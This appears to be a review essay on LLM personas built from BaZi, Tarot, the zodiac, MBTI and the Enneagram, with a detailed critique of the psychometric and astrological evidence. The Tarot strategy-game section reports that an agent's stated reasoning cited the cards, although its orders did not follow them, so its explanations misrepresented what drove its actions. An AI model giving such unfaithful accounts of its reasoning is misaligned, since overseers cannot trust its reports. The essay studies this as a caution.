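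Chen and Liu also had their models reason in a fixed order resembling the stages of the BaZi system. The models assessed the whole chart, ranked the interactions between symbols, and then matched the strongest interactions to events. This improved scores in some cases and lowered them in others. On the 2025 questions, DeepSeek-R1 gained 15 points on career and lost 20 on personality. Each subject had so few questions that swings of this size may be noise, and the results don't suggest that reasoning in this order reliably improves predictions.

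All five models beat the 25% expected from blind guessing, which Chen and Liu attribute to "non-trivial symbolic structure" in the questions. But blind guessing is too low a baseline. On Celebrity 50, the baseline models got between 35% and 43% right with the wrong person's birthday, presumably because some answers are more plausible than others whoever the question is about. The same may be true of the contest questions. Chen and Liu's significance test also seems to count repeated answers to the same question as separate evidence. With 200 questions, a score of 32% is a little over two standard errors above chance, which is far weaker evidence than the *p* < 10⁻⁷ they report for every model.

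*Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) presents a later benchmark that treats BaZi as cultural knowledge and tests how well models know it, without making claims about real lives. The questions and answers come from classical and modern BaZi texts, and DeepSeek helped write and check them, so a high score means agreement with those texts as DeepSeek interpreted them. Six recent systems scored 71% to 86% on questions about the rules and 52% to 62% on questions about particular charts.

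The systems' scores on the chart questions varied widely by subject, averaging 75.7% on personality but only 37.0% on career. Chen and Liu's models also did much better on personality than on career, where they scored between 23% and 31%. This would be expected if models have learned how BaZi writers describe people but can't tell from a chart what happened to them. Every system in Li and Huang's test also did worse on questions about outcomes recorded in the source than on questions about interpreting rules. A model can therefore probably write a character that a BaZi reader would recognise, even though the chart doesn't predict the life of a real person born at that hour.

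### Tarot as advice in a strategy game

Tarot has been used to advise an agent rather than to define its character. In a typical reading, the reader lays out cards in set positions, such as past influence or present concern, and interprets each card according to its position (*Interpretive Cultures*, 2026). In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chan (2026) gave an agent readings of this kind while it played a strategy game. The agent received new cards each round as advice on its next move, and a separate persona prompt defined its character.

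The game is a version of Diplomacy set in China's Warring States period. Players negotiate and then move simultaneously. Seven agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, each controlled one state. To win, a state had to hold 14 of the 27 supply centres or have the most after 20 rounds. Only Han, the weakest state, received the Tarot cards. Its prompt showed three cards, representing its situation, a hidden influence and a recommended posture. Each card had a short meaning and a one-word instruction. In one round, the reversed Three of Swords meant recovery from betrayal and came with the instruction "retreat". Han's agent had to explain how the cards applied to the board and then give its orders.

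Chan ran 61 games in six conditions:

- Eleven control games replaced the cards with a prompt of similar length that asked about threats, possible allies and important territory.
- Ten games used Tarot.
- Ten used the I Ching, a Chinese divination text that people consult by sorting yarrow stalks.
- Ten used the I Ching with its English commentary scrambled, although the name of each passage and some of the Chinese text remained readable.
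- Ten used the I Ching during play but not in the reflections that Han wrote between games.
- Ten used it only in those reflections.

Han never won in any condition. With Tarot it played much more passively, holding its position in 61% of orders, compared with 44% in the control games, and moving in 20%, compared with 45%. Yan won seven of the eleven control games and Qin won one, whereas with Tarot Qin won five of the ten games and Yan won three.

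Chan treats the link between Tarot and Qin's victories as suggestive. The *p*-value is 0.006 when the Tarot games are compared with the control, I Ching and scrambled games together, but 0.064 when they are compared with the control games alone. Both figures overstate the evidence because the games were not independent. Every agent carried memories from one game to the next, and each condition was a single series of linked games, so the comparison is effectively between one Tarot series and one control series. Series can differ a lot even under the same condition. Across four I Ching series, the share of games in which the state of Chu broke into Qin's home territory ranged from 40% to 100%.

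Han does not seem to have become passive because it followed cautious advice from the cards. By Chan's count, 58% of Tarot cards lean towards defence, but the main posture of a spread did not predict what Han did that round (*p* = 0.69), even though Han mentioned the cards by name in 82% of its reasoning.

Chan then tested the prompts without memory or live opponents. The model faced 40 positions from real games, eight times each with each of the control, I Ching and Tarot prompts. The Tarot prompt changed the model's moves somewhat more than random variation would, but had no clear effect on how often Han held its position. Han's passivity in the full games therefore seems to come from accumulated memories and the other players' behaviour, or from something peculiar to that one series.

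Checking Han's orders against each spread shows that the agent had not adopted the caution of the cards. Someone who saw only the orders and the agent's explanations would probably conclude that it had, which is a warning for research on values. The experiment also cannot establish that Tarot itself mattered, because it had no scrambled Tarot condition, and the Tarot prompt included a recommended posture while the control prompt contained only questions.

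### Twelve zodiac agents

A much smaller project uses the zodiac. In January 2026 a programmer posted "What if AI agents had Zodiac personalities?" on the forum Hacker News. The code is on GitHub at baturyilmaz/what-if-ai-agents-had-zodiac-personalities. The programmer described the project as a fun game for playing moral dilemmas with friends, and did not claim to believe in the signs.

In hapticpaper's *Show HN* (2026), twelve agents, one for each zodiac sign, answer the same yes-or-no dilemmas. All run on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, each with its own personality description. The repository includes the questions, a table of answers and a short analysis of the patterns. According to a summary in the post, the method is useful because only the description changes, which shows where the descriptions "predictably shift decisions".

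"Predictably" is too strong. In the Hacker News discussion, which the website frontpage reproduces, the commenter gwern pointed out that the supposedly different personalities gave very similar answers. Gwern added that some of the remaining differences must be chance, since the post did not mention asking each question many times. Chance alone can make the signs seem to have different personalities. Suppose the model answers yes to a dilemma 80% of the time, whatever its sign. All twelve agents would then say yes in only about 7% of runs (0.8¹²). In the other 93% or so, at least one sign would disagree with the rest, and readers could easily attribute the difference to that sign's supposed traits.

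Don Hopkins, who worked on the computer game *The Sims*, described a similar effect in the same discussion. The designers wrote a personality profile for each zodiac sign, and the game displayed the sign whose profile was closest to a character's traits. The sign had no effect on behaviour, but testers complained that its influence on their characters was too strong and asked the designers to reduce it.

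If the programmer repeated each dilemma many times, with and without the personality descriptions, the project could show whether these twelve descriptions change this model's answers. That would be a modest but legitimate finding about prompts. It would not show whether the sign's name or its description changed the answers, and it would not be evidence about people born under any sign.

### Many characters, no answer key

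No published benchmark appears to combine personas from astrology, Tarot, MBTI and the Enneagram to measure value adaptation. The closest is the Plastic Labs evaluation, which instead scores predictions of a persona's opinions.

Researchers could use Tarot and BaZi to generate many detailed personas. A spread of three Tarot cards, any of which may be reversed, can come out in more than 3.6 million ways, and BaZi can turn any birth date into a detailed character with little effort. But neither system includes an independent record of how such a character should answer a question about values. Celebrity 50 has a record of careers and marriages, and the strategy game has a winner, but the zodiac dilemmas have no correct answers. A researcher could put the dilemmas to real Scorpios and use their answers as the target for a Scorpio persona. This would only make sense if Scorpios answered differently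 from other people.

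## How well do MBTI and Enneagram types measure people?

Researchers can only set a real target for an INTJ persona if a questionnaire can reliably identify INTJs, and if INTJs differ from other people in more than their answers to it. Critics of the MBTI point out that about half of people get a different four-letter type when they retake the test. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes it, reports test-retest correlations above 0.80, which is good for a personality test. Both figures are right, because the correlations are for the scales behind the type.

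### Steady scales, unsteady types

Each MBTI letter records only which side of a cut-off a person's continuous score falls on. Ross and Stricker (1962), in *The Intercorrelations and Reliability of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Scales*, examined the reliability of the scores and the letters separately in high school and college students.

MBTI scores do well on internal consistency, which is how closely a person's answers to the questions on one scale agree. Psychologists usually want at least 0.70. The Myers-Briggs Company's *History Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs® Assessment* reports 0.90 or more for every scale in a nationally representative sample of 3,009 people. *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* (Erford et al., 2025) covers 193 studies with 57,170 participants, and the ten articles that reported internal consistency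 gave values between 0.845 and 0.921. According to the Myers & Briggs Foundation's summary, the review found no retest studies outside the test's own manual, though the Foundation says it missed several from the early 2000s.

Retest results for the MBTI come mostly from its publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, or from older research. The company found correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 in an international sample of 1,721 people who took the current version twice within 15 weeks. Correlations for an earlier version were 0.94 to 0.97 after one month but only 0.57 to 0.81 after four years.

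Capraro and Capraro's 2002 meta-analysis also found good reliability overall. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator® Instrument* puts most of its results between 0.80 and 0.87, with more variation on the thinking-feeling scale. A later meta-analysis could combine only three retest studies, which were mainly of college-age students and had quite different results. It estimated reliability at 0.75 or higher for three of the scales and 0.61 for thinking-feeling. That pair of letters most affected whether agents cooperated in the games by Besta and colleagues.

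The four-letter type is much less stable than the scores. In *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* (2020), Michael Moffa quotes psychologist David Pittenger's finding that up to 50% of people change type within five weeks. In *Measuring the MBTI ... and coming up short* (1993), Pittenger concluded that the test does not meet many basic standards for psychological tests, and in 2005 he urged "extreme caution" in using it for counselling. The publisher also reports that only about half of people get the same four letters when they retake the test.

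Simple arithmetic shows how reliable scales can produce unstable types. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, the two sets of results have a correlation of *r*, and the cut-off is at the median. The probability that a person gets the same letter twice is

*p* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. If *r* is 0, the second letter is a coin toss and *p* is 0.5. If *r* is 1, the letter never changes. For *r* = 0.85, the arcsine is 1.016, which gives *p* = 0.5 + 0.323, or about 0.82. If the four letters change independently of one another, the probability of keeping all four is *p*⁴, or about 0.46.

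| Retest correlation | Same letter on one scale | Same four letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 69% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 35% |
| 0.85 | 82% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 65% |

With the publisher's correlations for its four scales (0.86, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81), the formula predicts that 43% of people will keep their type. In the publisher's data, just over half did. The formula's figure is probably a little low because the real cut-offs are not exactly at the median, and when most people are on one side of a cut-off, fewer are close enough to cross it. For the four-year interval, the formula predicts that 23% will keep their type if all four scales are as stable as the worst one, and 41% if all four are as stable as the best one. Even if every scale had a correlation of 0.97, the highest the publisher reports, 28% of people would change type.

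### The publisher's replies on stability

If a researcher recruits forty INTJs, about twenty would still be INTJs the next month. The Myers-Briggs Company replies that random placement would give people the same type only 6.25% of the time, so the MBTI does eight times better than chance. This is true, and it refutes the claim that the letters are random, but the researcher still needs to know how many participants would keep their type.

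The company also objects that nobody holds other tests to this standard, since nobody reports how often people keep the same combination of Big Five categories. This is a fair point, because if psychologists split each Big Five trait into high and low, and each trait had a retest correlation of 0.85, only about 38% of people would get the same five labels on a retest. But psychologists normally use the Big Five scores themselves, whereas MBTI users normally use the letters. The objection therefore supports the MBTI's questions but doesn't weaken the case against its types.

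According to the company, 90% of people keep at least three letters, and the letter that changes is usually the one that was least clear. Any continuous scale cut in two would behave this way, so the pattern doesn't support the idea of distinct types. With a retest correlation of 0.85, a person whose first score is a tenth of a standard deviation from the cut-off has a 56% chance of getting the same letter again, and a person one standard deviation away has a 95% chance.

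Finally, the company argues that nobody should rely on the questionnaire alone. People are supposed to discuss the result with a certified practitioner, or go through an online equivalent, and settle on a "best-fit" type. That type may well be more stable, but it is partly the person's own choice, so the questionnaire's retest figures don't apply to it. AI researchers also rarely have types obtained this way. Besta and colleagues checked their agents with the free 16Personalities test, and the company itself warns that free tests typically lack evidence of reliability and validity. Evidence about the official test doesn't apply to these free tests.

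### What a letter leaves out

A letter would lose information even if it never changed. On a bell curve, people above the median average about 0.80 standard deviations above it, and people below average the same distance below it. The letter records only which half a person is in, so it drops all the differences within each half. If a score has a straight-line relationship with some other quality, replacing the score with a letter multiplies the correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.80.

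If introversion scores correlate at 0.30 with how highly people rate some value, the letter I or E will correlate with it at only 0.24. The share of variation explained falls from 9% to less than 6%, and a researcher using the letter would need about 57% more participants to have the same chance of detecting the relationship.

The loss would not matter if people came in two kinds, because the letter would then contain the important information and the finer differences would be mostly noise. The publisher's theory is that preferences for thinking and for feeling do differ in kind, and are not larger and smaller amounts of one thing. If so, scores should form two humps, with relatively few people in the middle.

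MBTI and Enneagram types don't measure people well. In *How accurate are popular personality test frameworks at predicting life outcomes?*, Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka (2024) used their own MBTI-style test on American participants. The scores on every scale roughly formed a single bell curve, with most people near the middle, where a letter is least informative and most likely to change.

A single hump in the scores does not strictly rule out two kinds of people. Two equally large groups with bell curves of the same width merge into one hump if their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. But with that much overlap, even the best cut-off would put at least 16% of people in the wrong group. Across four independent letters, at most about half of people would get their true type. Hidden types could therefore explain the shape of the scores, but only if the questionnaire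 often gets the type wrong.

*Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (McCrae and Costa, 1989) provides the most direct evidence against distinct types. McCrae and Costa compared MBTI results with Big Five scores for 468 people aged 19 to 93, using both self-reports and ratings by people who knew the participants. They found no support for either/or preferences or qualitatively distinct types. In their view, the MBTI measures four relatively independent dimensions.

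In a letter to Ferretti and colleagues, the publisher compares a preference to handedness. It argues that most people can use either hand but prefer one, and that calling someone right-handed is more practical than giving a score. That label works because most people clearly favour one hand. The analogy assumes that MBTI preferences are just as clear, but most people's MBTI scores are close to the middle. The publisher also mentions that MBTI reports grade each preference as slight, moderate, clear or very clear, a sensible practice that restores some of the information the type letters leave out.

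### Four traits out of five

The MBTI scales do measure something, since each has its largest correlation with a different Big Five trait. This finding comes from a meta-analysis of seven samples with 2,243 people in all, published by The Myers-Briggs Company and written by one of its researchers (Arneson, 2016).

| MBTI scale | Closest Big Five trait | Size of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–introversion | Extraversion | 0.79 |
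| Sensing–intuition | Openness | 0.65 |
| Judging–perceiving | Conscientiousness | 0.53 |
| Thinking–feeling | Agreeableness | 0.42 |

Arneson adjusted these figures upwards to allow for measurement error, so the correlations between actual scores are lower. Even after the adjustment, the two extraversion scales share about 62% of their variation (the square of the correlation), while thinking–feeling and agreeableness share only about 18%. A researcher who writes a "Feeling" persona as agreeable is therefore relying on a fairly loose connection.

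The MBTI has no scale for neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and other negative emotions. Neuroticism's largest correlation in Arneson's table is 0.27, with introversion. The company replies that neuroticism was not part of Jung's or Myers's theory. This explains why the scale is missing, but two people with the same four letters may still differ greatly in how easily they become anxious.

The company also argues that anyone who says the MBTI has no validity should say the same of the Big Five, because the two overlap so much. This is a good reply to the claim that the MBTI is worthless, since the overlap is convergent evidence that its scales measure recognised traits. The company also cites Bess, Harvey and Swartz (2003), who analysed the 94 questions of an older version and found the four predicted dimensions. But all this evidence concerns the scales. A strong correlation with extraversion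 shows that the MBTI measures extraversion, but it doesn't show that extraverts and introverts are two kinds of people.

The MBTI may also capture something that the Big Five misses. The Myers-Briggs Company lists studies in which MBTI scores improved on Big Five predictions of trust and of how people explain others' behaviour. Another company document, *Reliability and validity of the MBTI® instrument*, cites a conference paper in which the judging scale predicted academic performance better than conscientiousness. Ferretti and colleagues found that three Big Five traits together predicted their own judging scale only moderately (0.43). They conclude that judging is more than a mixture of those traits, although some of the unexplained part must be measurement error.

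Jung's theory goes beyond four useful scales by claiming that everyone has underlying preferences that are more natural to them, whatever they do in a given situation. This claim is hard to test. The Myers-Briggs Company explains that behaviour doesn't always reveal a person's type because people can act "out of preference", so an introvert may be an inspiring public speaker. If quiet behaviour confirms that someone is an introvert but outgoing behaviour doesn't count against it, observers can never show that the type is wrong, and the person's own opinion of which description fits best decides their type.

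### Do types predict behaviour?

The company's best evidence on behaviour comes from a study of managers by Anderson, Kulas and Thompson (2018). They asked 160 students to rate sixteen imaginary managers, one for each type, and compared these ratings with other people's ratings of 4,450 real managers whose types were known. Real managers resembled the imaginary manager of their own type and differed from the one of the opposite type. The comparison is useful because the real managers did not rate themselves. However, the same pattern would appear if types did not exist, because people who differ on more letters will on average differ on more traits.

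Schaubhut (2013) had 1,886 people read several type descriptions and rate how well each fitted them. For all sixteen types, people on average gave the highest rating to the description that matched their test result. The difference was large for five types, such as ESTJ, but small for INTJ and INFJ. The company says that this refutes the comparison between MBTI and horoscopes. It partly does, because the Barnum effect (people's tendency to accept vague, general descriptions of themselves as accurate) cannot explain why they prefer one description to another that is equally flattering.

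But recognising oneself in a description is a weak test. The company calls the MBTI's questions "clear-purpose", meaning that it doesn't try to hide what they measure. Someone who has just reported that they like order and planning will naturally agree with a description of a person who does. The questionnaire check by Besta and colleagues was circular in the same way.

Workplace results are mixed. Hammer's 1996 review, which the company quotes, called the relationship between type and overall job satisfaction "equivocal" but found clearer patterns for particular aspects of a job, such as relations with co-workers. The company says employers should not use the MBTI for hiring, because candidates could easily fake their answers and a preference is not a skill. It also says it has not validated the test for predicting performance, which limits what anyone can infer about a person from the four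 letters.

None of these studies measured values. The thinking-feeling pair sounds the most relevant, but it doesn't identify which values a person holds. The company describes feeling types as people who consider how a decision affects others and "whether it agrees with your values", and two such people could still reach opposite decisions about loyalty to a family or a country. Elsewhere, the company lists values among the influences on behaviour that lie outside personality. At best, MBTI scores could have whatever links with values the corresponding Big Five traits have, and converting the scores to letters would weaken those links further.

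### The Enneagram

The Enneagram has been studied less than the MBTI. In *The Enneagram*, Hook, Hall and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies with 104 independent samples and found mixed evidence of reliability and validity, though scores for the nine types correlated with the Big Five and other measures roughly as the theory would predict.

There is no single official Enneagram test, so the reliability of a result depends on the questionnaire. In one of the best known, the Riso–Hudson Enneagram Type Indicator, respondents choose one statement from each of 144 pairs. *Effects of Personality Types on the Performance of Educational Teams* gives its overall internal consistency as 72%, which is just above the usual minimum of 70% and well below the MBTI's figures.

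The structure of the answers is a bigger problem. Factor analysis looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If each Enneagram type had its own distinct set of characteristics, researchers should find nine groups. Hook and colleagues report that studies have typically found fewer, and that the results only partly agree with the theory. Forced-choice questions may explain some of this. When respondents must choose between statements for different types, a point for one type is a point another doesn't get, so the nine scores can't vary independently.

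Even finding nine factors would only show that there are nine dimensions. To test the typology's central claim, that people fall into nine groups, researchers would need to look for clusters of people with similar scores. Hook and colleagues found no study that had used clustering methods to derive the nine types.

Besides the wings, Enneagram theory says that people take on features of one other type under stress and of another when they feel secure. Under stress, the types move in the order 1–4–2–8–5–7–1 or 3–9–6–3, and in security they move the opposite way. According to the theory, a Type 5 resembles a Type 7 under stress and a Type 8 when secure. Hook and colleagues found little research to support either wings or movement between types. Enneagram teachers also disagree about whether stress brings out only the unhealthy side of the other type or can bring out both sides.

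These rules make a person's type harder to disprove. A Type 5 can behave like a Five, like a Four or Six through the wings, like a Seven under stress and like an Eight when secure. Every type is compatible with five of the nine patterns in this way. Unless an interviewer records in advance which wing is dominant and whether the person is under stress, most behaviour will fit the type.

The core fears are hard to check for a different reason. According to the theory, a Type 5 fears being helpless or incompetent, but people are often unaware of the motives behind their type. If someone denies the fear, it is hard to determine from a questionnaire whether they are unaware of it or the theory is wrong about them. Besta and colleagues were drawn to the Enneagram by its account of motives, which is the part with the least evidence.

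Many people who use the Enneagram would say this misses its purpose. Hook and colleagues explain that most teachers treat finding a type only as a means to help people become more aware of their habits and more compassionate towards themselves. Several studies found benefits for personal or spiritual growth, but results for specific outcomes were less consistent. TPN.health's *What Does Research Say About The Enneagram Personality Typology System (EPS)?* quotes the review's findings that some programmes improved communication, relationships, anxiety or self-esteem, while others had no significant effect on psychological well-being, ego development or self-acceptance.

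Hook and colleagues list a better relationship between therapist and client, among other items, only as uses of the Enneagram that therapists have described in the clinical literature. This is much weaker than showing that these uses work. Some accounts, such as Shermer's *The Fallacy of the Enneagram Personality*, overstate the evidence by calling the same items "proven benefits".

It is reasonable to defend the types as aids to reflection, because even an inaccurate description can start a useful conversation, and people may benefit from discussing their fears whatever type they are assigned. Researchers could test whether the types contribute anything by giving some participants a description of the wrong type and comparing the results. But someone who wants to know what Type 5 people value needs the type to be accurate about them, not just useful for reflection.

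### Predicting life outcomes

Ferretti and colleagues, who work on the website Clearer Thinking, compared the frameworks. They paid 559 participants in the United States and asked them about 37 "life outcomes", including life satisfaction, close relationships, promotions, criminal convictions, religiousness and political conservatism, though some items, such as age and sex, are not really outcomes. The team wrote its own tests for all three frameworks, partly because the official MBTI is a commercial product. The MBTI-style and Big Five tests had 60 questions each.

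They then tried to predict each outcome from the Big Five scores, from the MBTI-style results and from the Enneagram type. They used regression, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best fits the data. To avoid rewarding a framework just for having more scores to combine, they fitted each model on nine tenths of the participants, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every participant had been in a test group. They report accuracy as *R*, which is similar to a correlation. An *R* of 0 means that the model predicts no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect prediction.

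| Information used | Average *R* over 37 outcomes |
|---|---|
| Big Five scores | 0.23 |
| Big Five scores without neuroticism | 0.18 |
| MBTI-style scores | 0.15 |
| MBTI-style letters | 0.11 |

Each letter showed only whether a person scored above or below the median. Splitting scores this way should multiply correlations by about 0.80, which would reduce 0.15 to 0.12, close to the actual figure of 0.11. Adding the MBTI-style results to the Big Five did not improve the predictions at all.

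Most of the gap between the MBTI-style letters and the Big Five therefore comes from the missing neuroticism scale and the conversion of scores into letters. Ferretti and colleagues accept that the remaining difference, between 0.15 and 0.18, could be a fluke. The effect of neuroticism also depends on the choice of outcomes. Participants reported their life satisfaction, suicidal feelings and the impact of past trauma in the same survey as their personality, and people prone to negative emotions will tend to answer all of it more negatively. More objective outcomes might have shown a smaller advantage for the Big Five.

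The Enneagram type did substantially worse than the Big Five but better than the four MBTI-style letters, which is surprising because each person had only a single type number. One possible reason is that Type 6 is described as anxious and Type 4 as temperamental, so the type may carry some of the information about neuroticism that the MBTI leaves out. The result suggests that Enneagram types are related to people's lives in some way, but it does not show that there are nine types or that the theory of fears and desires is correct.

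All of these predictions are weak. An *R* of 0.23 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in an outcome, and 0.11 to about 1%. Big Five scores help a little on average across many people, but they are not enough to describe a particular person's life with confidence, and a four-letter MBTI type alone would help even less.

The publisher objected that the study did not use the real MBTI, which is a legitimate criticism because a homemade test may be worse than the official one. The team compared its test with the types that 118 participants remembered from earlier tests. It matched 72% of individual letters and 32% of full types. Some mismatches must come from poor memory or poor earlier tests, but the agreement is too low to establish how well the official MBTI would do. The team offered to run the comparison with the official test if the publisher would provide it free for research.

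Another objection was that the MBTI "is not designed to predict life outcomes". Yet the same letter cites research linking type to entrepreneurship, teaching performance and dreams, and the publisher's website has a section on predictive validity. The publisher can reasonably say that nobody should use the test to select employees, but it is inconsistent to present successful predictions as evidence for the test while dismissing weak ones as irrelevant.

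*Personality Tests Aren't All the Same. Some Work Better Than Others*, in Scientific American, called the MBTI-style test "literally" halfway between science and astrology, because its accuracy was about half that of the Big Five and sun signs had no accuracy at all. These accuracies are correlations, and the publisher was right that correlations should not be compared like distances on a ruler. But the usual correction is to square them, and by that measure the MBTI-style test was only about a quarter as accurate as the Big Five.

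The publisher also says in its letter that the MBTI is popular largely because people find it accurate and useful. In its surveys, 96% of about 1,500 people who had received a proper interpretation would recommend it. But people's satisfaction with a test does not always match its accuracy. In a later study by Ferretti and colleagues, 241 people rated how accurately each report described them. The MBTI-style report had the highest average rating (1.7), narrowly ahead of the Big Five (1.6). The Enneagram had the lowest (1.3), although the Enneagram type had predicted people's lives better than the MBTI-style letters. Big Five reports can also be less pleasant to read, because being described as low in agreeableness is less flattering than being called a "thinking" type. In another group of 236 people, 19% disagreed that their Big Five report made them feel good about their personality, compared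 with 10% for the MBTI-style report.

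## Do zodiac signs or Tarot cards say anything about a person's character?

Retest figures are useful for judging the MBTI, but they can't show whether a zodiac sign or a Tarot card is a good measure of character. A high figure counts in favour of a questionnaire because people could have answered differently the second time. A zodiac sign depends only on date of birth, which never changes, so getting the same sign twice isn't evidence that it measures character.

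How often two Tarot readings give the same person the same card depends only on how the reader chooses it. Two random draws from the 22 major arcana match 4.5% of the time, and two calculations from the same birth date always match, but the calculated card is no more informative about the person than a drawn one.

Researchers can learn more by testing whether different astrologers or Tarot readers reach the same conclusion from the same chart or cards, and whether that conclusion fits the person.

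### Matching charts to people

Many astrologers say that the sun sign is only a small part of a birth chart, which shows the positions of the sun, moon and planets at the time and place of birth. The physicist Shawn Carlson therefore tested whole charts in an experiment that astrologers helped design. *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983) describes the method in detail, and *Nature* published the results as *A double-blind test of astrology* (1985).

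Volunteers documented their time of birth and took the California Personality Inventory, which has 480 true-or-false questions and gives 18 scores. For each birth chart, an astrologer received three sets of scores, one from the chart's owner and two from other volunteers, and chose the best match. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the advising astrologers predicted that astrologers would be right at least half the time. The test was double-blind, with code numbers in place of names, so neither Carlson nor the astrologers knew which volunteer each chart or set of scores belonged to.

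The astrologers chose correctly for 40 of 116 charts, or 34%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 43%, so the result is consistent with guessing but not with the astrologers' prediction.

In the other half of the experiment, astrologers wrote personality descriptions from the charts, and volunteers tried to pick their own from a set of three. Of the 83 volunteers, 28 succeeded, again 34%. Carlson drew no conclusion from this because the volunteers could not reliably recognise their own questionnaire scores either, so their failure to recognise the astrologers' descriptions was not evidence that the descriptions were wrong.

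Carlson's statistics are still in dispute. Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, points out that Carlson planned to count how often astrologers picked the right scores as their first or second choice, but never reported the combined figure. They did so in 86 of 116 cases (74%), compared with the 67% expected from guessing (*p* = 0.054). The astrologers also rated how well each set of scores fitted the chart, from 1 to 10, and the correct sets tended to get slightly higher ratings (*p* = 0.037).

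Ertel is right that Carlson should have reported the combined figure, and that a small study can miss a small effect. But both *p*-values are one-tailed, and they would roughly double in a two-tailed test, which also covers results against astrology. Ertel treats the ratings as a replication, although they came from the same astrologers judging the same scores. The astrologers also did no better when they were most confident. Only five of the 19 sets they rated 9 or 10 were correct. Ertel accepts that these results are not enough to verify astrology.

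Almost forty years later, Greenberg and Ferretti (2024) reported a larger test in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* They took advice from six astrologers and recruited 152 others who had some experience and expected to beat chance. The recruits read detailed information about twelve people, including their life stories and how they described their own personalities. For each person, the recruits tried to pick the real birth chart from a set of five.

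Guessing would give an average of 2.4 correct answers out of twelve. The astrologers averaged 2.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.29 to 2.70, and none got more than five right. The five who called themselves world-class experts thought they had got about ten right, but averaged 2.2.

The astrologers also rarely agreed with one another. Two astrologers with similar experience chose the same chart 21% to 28% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing (kappa 0.01 to 0.10). Such low agreement limits how accurate astrologers can be, because two people who both choose the right chart necessarily agree. If a group's average accuracy is *a*, pairs will agree at least *a*² of the time, so agreement of 22% means that average accuracy can't be much above 47%.

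One result was more favourable to astrology. The 17 participants whom Greenberg and Ferretti could confirm as professional astrologers averaged 3.29 correct answers (*p* = 0.003). However, they ran this analysis on request after seeing the main results, and the six professionals with the strongest credentials averaged only 2.83. All the astrologers also judged the same twelve people, so a chart that was easy to guess for some irrelevant reason would have raised many scores at once. Greenberg and Ferretti recommend a new test with only professionals and more people to match.

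Other research gives little reason to expect a different outcome. *Is Astrology Relevant to Consciousness and Psi?* (Dean and Kelly, 2003) combined more than forty controlled studies and found that astrologers did not perform significantly better than chance, even at judging whether someone was extraverted. In an experiment described in *The effect of horoscopes on women's relationships* (2001), 45 astrologers who rated people's personalities from their birth charts did slightly worse than another 45 who guessed.

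### People who know their sign

For a short time, there seemed to be good evidence linking sun signs to personality. Astrologers describe six signs (Aries, Gemini, Leo, Libra, Sagittarius and Aquarius) as outgoing and the other six as reserved. In 1978 the astrologer Jeff Mayo, with White and the well-known psychologist Hans Eysenck, published personality test results from 2,324 adults. People with each of the outgoing signs scored above average on extraversion, and people with each of the reserved signs scored below it. The differences were small but statistically significant. *Alternative Explanations in Science* (Kelly and Saklofske, 1981) reports that two studies soon confirmed the finding and two others failed to.

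The likely explanation is self-attribution, in which people who know the traits their sign is supposed to have describe themselves accordingly. For example, a Leo who has often read that Leos are outgoing may more easily remember parties they enjoyed when asked whether they like parties.

Mayo, White and Eysenck had considered this explanation and rejected it, partly because the participants who said they didn't know how to interpret an astrological chart, about two thirds of the total, did not score significantly differently from the rest. They assumed that these people knew nothing of astrological principles, but many people who can't read a chart still know that Leos are supposed to be outgoing. The participants were also unusually interested in astrology, since all of them had asked Mayo for astrological predictions.

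Later studies supported the self-attribution explanation. Pawlik and Buse tested students in Hamburg in 1979 and found that the students' beliefs about their signs could account for the effect. Eysenck and his colleague Nias then tested more than 1,000 children and a separate group of adults chosen because they knew nothing about astrology. Neither group showed the effect, and Eysenck accepted that self-attribution explained the original result.

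Reminding people of astrology may be enough to influence their answers. *Intelligence and Individual Differences in Astrological Belief* (Edwards, March and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers could reproduce the extraversion result only with people who knew about astrology and had been told that the study was about it. In a 1974 experiment described by Kelly and Saklofske, reading a horoscope before a personality test changed people's answers, even though the researchers had told them to describe their actual personality.

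Real Scorpios' answers are a problematic target for a Scorpio persona because participants may already know the Scorpio stereotype. Edwards and colleagues cite a survey in which 66% of Americans knew their sign, more than knew their blood type. If the researcher mentions astrology when recruiting, some participants may give the answers they think a Scorpio should give. The persona would then match its target because both reflect the same stereotype.

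Researchers can avoid self-attribution by not asking people about themselves. Gauquelin (1982), in *Zodiac and Personality*, collected 50,000 descriptions of character traits from the biographies of 2,000 successful people and found no support for the zodiac. Gauquelin was not hostile to astrology in general, and is best known for claiming that elite athletes are more likely to be born just after Mars has risen. Ertel defends that claim, but Edwards and colleagues say that it failed to replicate and that Gauquelin changed the definition of an elite athlete after seeing the data. Even if the claim were true, it would not support the zodiac signs.

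### Sun signs in large samples

Much larger studies have found no useful connection between sun signs and personality. *Disentangling stereotypes from social reality* (Lu et al., 2020) compared the birth dates and Big Five scores of 173,709 people in China. It found no significant difference between the supposedly outgoing and reserved signs, although a sample that large can reveal a difference of less than 0.02 standard deviations. The study also checked the adjective that Chinese people associate with each sign. Virgos, for example, did not describe themselves as more critical than people with other signs did.

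The slight variation in extraversion that Lu et al. first found across the twelve signs was no longer significant once they accounted for season of birth, because people born in summer were very slightly more extraverted. The largest seasonal difference was about 0.03 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person born in summer has about a 51% chance of being more extraverted than one born in winter.

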